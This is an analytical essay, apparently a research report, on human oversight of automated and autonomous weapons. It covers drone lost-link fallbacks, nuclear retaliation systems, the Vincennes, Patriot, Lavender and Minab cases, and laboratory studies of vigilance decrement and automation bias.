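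A drone flying home after losing its link can also endanger other aircraft. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that manufacturers and operators have used different lost-link procedures, which made the drones less predictable for air traffic controllers. ICAO's draft rules from 2023 would have the drone follow a pre-programmed, predictable flight path and send transponder code 7400, which tells controllers that it has lost its link. In *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, NASA researchers tested such procedures by flying simulated drones into a Texas airport among the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights and counting how often aircraft came too close to each other.

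Self-deactivation puts a definite end to the danger of an unsupervised weapon. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* describes the Shadow's version, a system that stops the engine and opens a parachute, either on command from the ground or by itself after events such as a loss of the uplink. It works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft could come down on someone or the enemy could recover it, and a false alarm means losing the aircraft. In the example above, a drone that deactivated itself after five random misses would last about 65 minutes. Designers also have to check how fallbacks combine. When two failures trigger different actions, PX4 carries out the more severe one.

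A weapon that loses its link and finishes an authorised attack is still attacking the target a human chose. The 2012 version of the American directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons to do this but barred them from selecting new targets. The danger is that the situation may change after approval, when nobody can call the weapon off. This adds little to the risk an ordinary shell already carries if the link fails five seconds before impact, but if it fails twenty minutes before, a targeted truck could stop beside a school before the weapon arrives.

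A weapon that continues freely after losing its link is the hardest to stop by jamming, which makes it appealing to militaries. This fallback also has the worst consequences when the detector is wrong. If the weapon is allowed to choose targets whenever it loses the link, a hill or a faulty antenna can lead it to do so. Under the burst conditions in the table, a weapon that waits for ten misses would start choosing its own targets after about three minutes on average, even with the operator at a working console.

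Continuing with a fixed plan is much less risky. According to PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, a drone on a pre-planned mission ignores the loss of manual control by default. A surveying drone can reasonably finish its route over a field because it makes no new decision that a person would want to review.

For most armed systems, a sensible sequence would be to stop selecting targets at once, hold for a while, then return, and deactivate only if returning fails. An air-defence gun on a ship under missile attack is a harder case, because the crew may die if the gun holds fire.

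### The Fire Scout over Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. The ground crew lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff (FlightGlobal, 2010). The helicopter should have returned to its airfield, but a Navy spokesman said this "did not happen as planned" (AVweb, *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*). It flew 23 miles in the wrong direction, into the restricted airspace around Washington.

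The Navy said the helicopter came within about 40 miles of Washington. Air defence commanders were about to send up F-16 fighters when the crew regained control after 20 minutes, according to Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010). Admiral Sandy Winnefeld said the military had considered shooting it down but was "not close" to doing so. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* also gives 20 minutes, during which it reports no communication with the helicopter.

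The Navy blamed a software anomaly. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week's reporting, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine. The software then probably dropped the routine, and the helicopter flew on. The crew restored the link by moving to a second ground control station.

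The helicopter detected that it had lost contact, since it was sending air traffic control the transponder signal for lost communications, but it did not start its fallback. ICAO's later rule about pilot action might not have prevented this, because the rule applies only after an aircraft has entered the lost state, and the stray command seems to have arrived just before that. A safer design would restart the timer after each command, so that if the link goes silent again, the fallback starts a few seconds later. Engineers can test for this fault by sending a single valid command at every moment of the countdown and then cutting the link again.

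In June 2011 the Pentagon's testing office called the Fire Scout's links fragile and claimed that more than half of the helicopter's missions had failed, according to Defense One's *Fire Scouts in theater outshine test performances* (2011). Navy officials replied that the helicopter was performing well in Afghanistan and at sea. Rear Admiral Bill Shannon also disputed how the testers counted missions, telling Breaking Defense (2011) that a five-minute dropout should not make a five-hour mission incomplete.

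Five minutes is less than 2% of such a mission, so the admiral had a point about surveillance flights. For human oversight, though, the percentage matters less than what the aircraft was doing in those minutes. In its annual report for 2011, the test office, DOT&E, still listed datalink reliability among the deficiencies to correct before wide fielding. In the operational test of a later model, the MQ-8C, DOT&E found that command and control was reliable and that no lost-link recovery was needed, but it assessed the overall system as not operationally effective.

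### How often links fail

Official data don't reliably show how often links are lost. In 2010, The Register called lost communications a routine event for unmanned aircraft, while ICAO said in its 2023 progress report that it expects the lost-link state to occur only rarely. Both can be right, because short interruptions may be common and declared losses rare.

The number of declared losses also depends on the timeout. In *Impact of the Frequency of Lost Links on Air Traffic Controllers’ Performance*, Strybel, Battiste and colleagues (2019) used a short and a long time limit for messages to derive two different numbers of lost links for a simulation with air traffic controllers. Two operators with identical radios could therefore report very different numbers of losses if their timeouts differ.

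In the United States, pilots and others can voluntarily report incidents to a NASA database. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* found that mechanical or link failures made up only 8% of its drone events, far behind rule violations and near-collisions. This figure is a share of reports, not a rate per flight, and it doesn't separate failed links from failed motors. The article also warns of bias because many drone users don't know the database exists. The NASA study *C2-Related Incidents Reported by UAS Pilots* was prompted by a lack of incident data on the human side of remote piloting, and GAO's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) questioned the accuracy and completeness of federal safety data on small drones.

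Individual cases at least show how bad the outcome can be. The Register mentions an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety protocols after its crew lost control of it. A US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Jamming has made lost links an everyday problem in Ukraine, and Ukrainian manufacturers have responded with drones that can finish an attack alone. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone then tracks it between camera frames and corrects the flight until impact, even if the video and commands stop. 24 Канал's *Українські дрони можуть працювати за умов глушіння зв'язку та роботи РЕБ* (2026) relays this account from Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former operator, who spoke to Business Insider. One such drone, the Hornet, can lose its satellite link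 in a steep dive even without jamming.

He stressed that the operator still makes the final choice of target. The makers of the LITAVR drone and of TFL-1, a guidance module that fits several types of drone, describe the same arrangement, in which their software takes over after the operator has marked a target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) likewise reports that pilots fly the drones manually and neural networks steer the last stretch. There is good documentation that this function exists, but not that it is reliable, since the descriptions come largely from Ukrainian soldiers and from companies with a product to sell.

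This fallback finishes an authorised attack, and its weak point is the tracking. If smoke hides the marked truck for a second, the software may start tracking a similar vehicle when the view clears. With the link down, the pilot can't see or correct the mistake, and the drone attacks a vehicle that nobody chose. A tracker can measure how well the current image matches the marked one and break off the attack when the match is poor, but smoke would then also make it abandon many attacks on the correct target.

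Reports of drones that select targets without a pilot rest on thinner evidence. In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukrainian commanders' only evidence was that the drone appeared to have no antenna. If there really was no antenna, nobody was steering the drone by radio, but it may have either recognised a type of target by itself or flown to a location stored before launch. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that Russian Geran drones can navigate towards their targets by comparing the terrain with stored images. This makes the second explanation more plausible, because a drone that navigates this way could reach its target without a radio link and without choosing the target itself.

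An observer can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a drone is flying itself when a pilot still controls it. On 29 September 2026 Russian forces released video of a drone strike on a business centre in Kyiv, far beyond the range of a direct radio link. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, said that a second drone circling above had relayed the pilot's signal. A RAND researcher and the head of a defence company told The Kyiv Independent that relays of this kind work. Beskrestnov also claims that Russia has hidden relays inside the city, partly because during another strike he saw no other drones in the air that could have carried the signal. The company head considers that technically possible, but it remains one side's claim.

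Outsiders therefore can't tell from video or wreckage whether a person chose the target. A log from the drone could help if it survived the explosion and recorded when the last valid command arrived and when the software locked on to the target.

### Silence as grounds to act

In all these designs, a machine that loses contact can at most continue with a task. Nuclear planners have gone further and treated loss of contact as part of the evidence that an attack has already happened.

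The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter on duty in 1985 so that it could still retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. David Hoffman describes it in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009), largely from the testimony of former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether its links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

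Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but, in Hoffman's account, rejected it. In the better-sourced version, people are in the loop at the last step, though press accounts often describe Perimeter as a machine that could end the world by itself. Russian commanders have since said that the system remains in service, though its present form is secret.

Perimeter needed several conditions because silence alone has too many innocent causes. But the conditions are not fully independent, since a nuclear accident near a command centre could cause both an explosion and dead links. The officers in the bunker were supposed to use their judgement at that point, with almost no information and very little time.

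Each new British prime minister writes instructions by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and each submarine carries its letter in a safe. The commander opens it only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, so the broadcast serves as a kind of heartbeat signal. The options in the letter are said to include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces and leaving the choice to the commander.

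A submarine crew can use a far longer timeout than a drone because a hidden submarine loses little by listening for several more days. After a false alarm, the commander would first open a safe and read a letter from the prime minister, which might order him not to fire. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so the public has never learned what they ordered.

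## Case investigations: people who were present but did not check

When people sit at working consoles but fail to check, the system's log lacks the gap that a lost link would leave, so investigators have to look for a mismatch between the machine's data and what the people did with it. The best-documented example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

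### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Aegis combat system on the Vincennes tracked aircraft by radar and read the codes their transponders sent in reply to a radio query. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared, 27 minutes late and headed towards the Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after the radar first detected it.

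According to Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's data tapes show the airliner climbing the whole time and answering only in Mode III. But the crew told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The F-14 label came from a stray transponder signal. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, but his transponder reader kept picking up signals from around the runway because its range setting did not follow the track automatically, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered in Mode II, and he took its code for the airliner's. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor then checked the flight timetable and reported no such flight, partly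 because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late.

The altitude errors came later. Fogarty's timeline includes both the computer's altitudes and those that crew members remembered.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the computer (feet) | Altitudes crew members recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 (first missile launched) | 12,950 | 10,000 and declining; 7,800; 6,000–7,000 |
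| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

These recollections are poor evidence of what people saw before the launch. Fogarty traced one memory of 7,800 feet to the wreckage, which fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. But the captain did receive reports of a descent before he fired. The petty officer who made most of them may have been reading out the shrinking distance, and others may have mistaken it for altitude. Navy medical staff suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

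The captain's air-warfare officer had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but passed the reports on without looking at it. He testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain was watching large screens that could not display altitude in real time.

The ship's equipment held two signs of trouble before the launch. One was that the computer's file on the track contained only Mode III when the crew began calling it an F-14, about four minutes before the launch. Software could have marked the label as unsupported, but not as wrong, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft wasn't an F-14.

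The other sign was in the ship's own radio warnings to the aircraft, which gave its altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet over about three minutes. Anyone who compared these numbers with the later reports of a descent would have noticed the conflict. The computer could not compare them because the reports were spoken. A current system could transcribe speech and check it against the radar track, but it would have had only the 20 to 30 seconds that Crowe estimated between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Crowe's simpler suggestion was to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

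The tapes also lack some of the most useful evidence, because analysts could not extract data from the display system. Fogarty therefore could not establish what the captain or his air-warfare officer did at their consoles, and investigators know only from testimony that the officer failed to check.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the computer. Crowe doubted that altitude would have settled the question, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal and issued the air-warfare officer a letter of censure. The Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. The reviewing officers were all judging their own forces, but Crowe has a point because the captain had other reasons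 to fire. The aircraft was closing, it had not answered the warnings, and the ship was already in a fight.

A later explanation partly blames the computer. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* quotes an account in which the computer changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy jet. The captain then asked about 4474 and was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots. An airport's website is a weak source, but Fogarty's timeline offers some support. Two minutes before the launch, one console briefly selected a track 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that does not rule out this mix-up. If it happened, the altitude data were still right, but the system had reused a number with no check that the captain knew.

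### Patriot, 2003

Patriot crews in the Iraq war, by contrast, had a system that misidentified friendly aircraft. The US Army uses Patriot to shoot down aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode it fires at a target unless an operator stops it, and in semi-automatic mode an operator must give the order.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet's transponder had not given a friendly reply. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the transponder modes and was working without its normal data connection to the wider air-defence network, because the connection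 equipment was still in transit.

The crew had few independent ways to check, so it would be harsh to say simply that they did not. The battery's computer could have detected hours before the Tornado appeared that it lacked a network connection and a set of codes. It could then have attached a warning to every classification that nothing outside the battery had confirmed it. The crew might still have fired, but they would have known how little evidence supported the classification.

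On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how commanders ordered the launchers brought from standby to ready so that they could respond if necessary. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. Keeping the launchers on standby had been the last human control over the launch, and the people who ended it seem to have thought they were only preparing to respond. The system had all the relevant data: the automatic mode, the waiting target and the change in launcher status. It could have required confirmation before treating that change as permission to fire.

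The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, summarised its review in January 2005. It judged Patriot a success against missiles, since the system had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas. But it found that crews ran the system largely in automatic mode and that the Army had trained them to trust the software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were few missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Some 60 Patriot units therefore had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, and even a very rare error would eventually kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control.

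In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, wrote that tests before the war had already shown that the system could misclassify targets, but the Army did not use these results to train crews on when to doubt it. Crews practised set drills and learned to react fast. Hawley did not think that handing control back to them would be enough, because a crew that has only watched a machine work lacks the skill to overrule it in the brief moment when it needs to.

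His argument explains why a log of the crew's behaviour might not have helped much. If every crew learns to accept the machine's classifications, a crew that accepts a false one will not stand out in the log. The useful record was the list of misclassifications from the tests. It existed before anyone was killed, and the Army could have shown it to the operators.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

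The crew that shot down the Tornado had only a minute to decide. The reported reviews in Gaza were even shorter, although the target was usually a person at home rather than an aircraft approaching a battery.

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. The army approved wide use of the lists after officers checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90% correct. The sources said the main check was whether the target was a man, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day.

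The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. No public log shows whether the sources or the military are right about the system or the review. The twenty-second figure is an officer's estimate of his own work and may not be typical of other units or later months.

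If the sources are right, the check could catch only one kind of mistake, a target who was not a man. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 men and 100 of them were not militants. A reviewer who confirmed only that each target was a man would approve all 1,000. Even with an hour per target, he would catch none of the 100 errors unless he also checked something else.

A short review time limits how much a reviewer can have checked. Nobody can listen to a ten-minute phone call in twenty seconds, so a reviewer who spent only twenty seconds on the case would not have heard the whole call during the review, though someone else might have listened to it earlier. An average review time is weaker evidence. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each of nine easy cases and 155 seconds on a hard one also averages twenty seconds, and may be doing good work. A long review time doesn't prove care either, since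 a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

The reported figures also raise doubts about the usual explanation, that the machine produced more targets than people could review. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. Unless the officer spent the rest of his shift on other duties, the army could have given him more time for each review. A low standard for approval would explain the figures at least as well as a lack of time.

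A system could better detect this failure by recording what each reviewer opened. If the case for striking a man rests on three intercepted calls and the reviewer opened none of them, the log shows that he approved the machine's conclusion without checking the evidence. The log wouldn't show whether a reviewer who opened all three calls thought about them.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports that Minab's general prosecutor counted 156 dead in early April, 120 of them pupils.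 In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a toll of at least 175, a figure Samaa TV attributes to Iranian officials.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October, and officials intended to withhold it until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of the detail therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously. United Nations investigators concluded in a September report that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

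The accounts agree on the targeting data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had built the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but noted them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder reports that when Bloomberg asked about the database's flaws, the agency pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts.

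The role of AI is less clear. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The school was entered in Maven under its old military classification, and Maven's recommended targets for the first day included it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that this does not establish that software decided to attack a school. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans kept the final authority, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people.

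Human error and reliance on AI can both be to blame here. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because staff who believe the software checks the data's age will take the absence of a warning to mean the data is current, even if the software has no such check. This is automation bias, even though the software made no wrong recommendation about the data's age.

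People did review the targets. Semafor reports that human reviewers would have looked at them in the last 24 to 48 hours, and that an anomaly would normally have led to a request for a software comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one. Reviewers who saw only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, so even an attentive review could have missed the error. The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, did not review the site. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and it might not have caught the error either.

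The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again for the sake of "expediency". If so, the system had detected a problem with the target before the strike, and its log may show who saw the alert and proceeded anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the staff who were waiting for Maven to flag errors, unless the alerts appeared in a different program from the one they used. The unpublished investigation could probably establish whether they did.

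An alert that people can dismiss with a click makes the failure easier to investigate but does little to prevent it. A hold would instead keep a target off the strike list until someone attached a recent image. Commanders had more than 1,000 targets to hit in the first 24 hours, so they would have noticed the delay, and some would have looked for a way around it. But a delay of a few hours seems worth accepting for a building that had stood there for years.

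Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions have already caught some anomalies. They check the target but do not establish whether the reviewer is checking anything.

### How many targets a person can review in Ukraine

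Ukraine should be the best place to measure how much people can review, since it has used AI to find targets during wartime for years. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The platform doesn't fire weapons, and people validate the targets and decide which ones justify using scarce munitions.

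At twelve thousand detections a week, a single analyst working day and night would have 50 seconds for each. With 20 analysts on duty at all times, each detection could get almost 17 minutes. Whether the volume is manageable therefore depends on the number of analysts, which the article doesn't give. Many detections probably don't need to be reviewed for a strike, because the same tank may appear in several videos or no drone may be available to attack it.

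The article discusses when validation stops being a real check, and describes a risk that exhausted analysts in Ukraine may start approving results without checking them. It gives no measured review times or error rates. The shortage of people makes the risk plausible. Frontline units have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. A force this short of people is unlikely to have many spare reviewers, although analysts who work on video can sit far from the front.

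Ukraine has dropped case-by-case human approval for some tasks. Its Octopus interceptor, for example, is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without it. The Cipher Brief defends this by arguing that waiting for approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. The argument is fairly strong when the target is a drone in the air, because a mistaken attack on one usually kills nobody. It is much weaker for a list of vehicles and people on the ground, where a person's refusal may be the only thing that prevents a death.

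To learn how many targets an operator can review, Ukraine's forces would need to record how many analysts work each shift and how long they spend reviewing, then compare their decisions with what was later found at the targets. The software could already supply the first two figures. The comparison requires someone to go back to old cases during a war, when new ones are always waiting.

### Selected failures and missing vetoes

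Investigators study these cases because people died in them, so the cases are a poor guide to how often unchecked approval leads to disaster. Suppose investigators found that crews had skipped a check in nine out of ten wrongful shootdowns. If crews also skip it in nine out of ten uneventful engagements, the finding is no evidence that skipping it raises the risk. Investigators need records of uneventful engagements to tell whether it does.

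The Vincennes inquiry contains a small part of such a record. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. The crews did not shoot down any of the aircraft they challenged. The inquiry gives totals but does not describe how each crew reached its decision, so nobody can tell how many looked at the altitude and how many just waited until the aircraft turned away.

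Records of good judgement in a particular case are even harder to find. On USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, the captain saw the same airliner at 11,000 feet, judged that it was no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft. His decision was easier because the airliner was not flying towards his ship. It is on record only because the Vincennes fired about a minute later. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, but the public did not learn of him until the 1990s.

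If an analyst rejects a target and nobody strikes it, there may also never be proof of whether the target was a militant or a civilian, whereas a wrongful strike leaves wreckage and witnesses. A count of known outcomes will therefore include a larger share of reviewers' mistaken approvals than of their correct refusals, and will make human review look less useful than it is.

The organisations under investigation own most of the logs that could correct these distortions. Civilian researchers have the same difficulty. *Signals in the Noise*, which is about AI agents and not weapons, notes that many of the most diagnostic traces, such as internal records of a model's activity, are proprietary. It recommends watching both what an agent does and how people respond to it. An armed force could do this by keeping records of every refusal and skipped alert as carefully as those of approvals, including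 on days when nothing went wrong.

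## Laboratory evidence: how operators lose attention and calibration

Experimenters can collect the records that armed forces rarely keep or publish. They decide in advance which machine outputs will be wrong and log every decision, including the routine ones. The drawbacks are that most participants are students and that participants know their mistakes won't crash an airliner.

### Watching for rare signals

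The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied watchkeeping during the Second World War because radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss contacts. In the clock test he published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. Participants had to press a key whenever it jumped twice as far, which happened about 12 times each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last half-hour of a two-hour watch. This decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a watch is called the vigilance decrement, and later researchers also found it in cyber intrusion detection, train operation and industrial process control.

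Warren Teichner reviewed vigilance experiments in 1974 and found that at least half of the decline in performance came in the first 15 minutes. If the same holds at a weapons console, cutting a two-hour watch to one hour would do little to prevent the decline. But Mackworth's participants maintained their initial performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

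Monitoring wears people out even when they have almost nothing to do. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The traditional explanation is boredom, but boredom alone does not explain well why participants rate these tasks as demanding, or why attention tends to decline more steeply when signals are hard to see. Other researchers still emphasize mind-wandering. The cause matters in practice because an extra task might help a bored supervisor but would not help an exhausted one.

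Researchers also disagree about what declines. A tired operator may become less willing to report a doubtful signal, or less able to distinguish it from the background. Suppose detections fall from 85% to 73%. If false alarms also fall, from 5% to 2%, then under standard signal-detection theory the operator has only become more cautious. If false alarms stay at 5%, the operator has become worse at distinguishing signals from the background. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that many vigilance experiments produce too few false alarms to separate the two explanations. The difference matters to an armed force because new instructions might correct excessive caution but would not restore an operator's ability to see the signal.

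### Why a machine that rarely fails is hard to supervise

Mackworth's participants had a single dull task. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults, and participants had to catch any that the software missed. For some participants the software caught 14 faults in every block, for others it caught nine, and for the rest it alternated between the two.

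The groups began at similar levels, but from the second block on, people whose software had constant reliability caught significantly fewer of its failures. The group with varying reliability was catching over 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group stayed low. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the other. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) covered two experiments with 40 people. It found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. So this effect, which researchers call complacency, seems to depend on having something else to do.

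In this work, detection suffered because the software's performance never changed. Within the constant group, whether the software caught 56% or 87.5% of the faults made no significant difference, so the results don't quite show that better machines make worse supervisors. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found more errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied, but that comparison does not separate the effect of high reliability from that of consistency.

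There is still good reason to expect trouble from a machine that almost never fails. If each output takes 30 seconds to check, an operator finds an error on average every four minutes when one output in eight is wrong, but only once in more than eight hours when one in a thousand is. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the likely result as a feedback loop. Each piece of good advice raises trust and makes the next check seem less necessary. Skipping a check usually does no harm, so the operator skips more. A failure lowers trust by more than good advice raises it, but the operator of a very reliable machine may not see one for months.

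The word "complacency" is in dispute. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove carelessness. An operator with three tasks has to divide their attention, and will miss some faults even if they check each gauge as often as they should. Before calling an operator complacent, a researcher has to work out how much checking would have been enough.

### Missed events and wrong advice

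An aid can mislead its user by failing to report a problem or by giving bad advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 students had to respond to 100 events, and half the students had the aid. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the aided group that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

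Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. The paper's discussion section lists the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the mean of 2.44 misses implies 59%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

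Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the result as an alarm about modern cockpits. Yet the students with the aid did better overall. Subtracting the ordinary events from the totals shows where they gained and lost:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
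| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gained about eleven correct responses and lost about six. If an error on one of the twelve does more than about twice the harm of an ordinary error, they were better off without the aid. For a weapon, following a wrong instruction to fire is presumably far more than twice as harmful as being slow to notice a gauge.

The students underestimated the computer. It was right 94% of the time, and on average they put its reliability at about 82%, but they still followed it. An armed force that surveyed its operators to find out whether they trusted a system too much could therefore get a reassuring but useless answer.

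### Targeting and aircraft identification

Mary Cummings, who studies human supervision of automation, extended the argument to military decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). Once a computer presents a solution, people tend not to look for contradictory information, and she argued that time pressure makes this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in command and control, where conditions change and no aid is perfectly reliable. She mostly argued from existing research, but Manzey and colleagues summarise a 2007 experiment by Ericka Rovira and others that tested a similar claim. Aids improved simulated command-and-control decisions when their advice was right and reduced accuracy when it was wrong, especially when they recommended a specific best decision.

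*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a curve from distrust through over-reliance to more balanced reliance.

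The data only weakly support that reading. The main measure counts every switch, so a person who switched only when the advice was correct would look just as biased as one who switched only when it was wrong. Participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would average 2.5. Taking advice is hardly a sign of bias in someone who can't tell two aircraft apart. The survey also can't isolate the effect of time pressure. People switched slightly more in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

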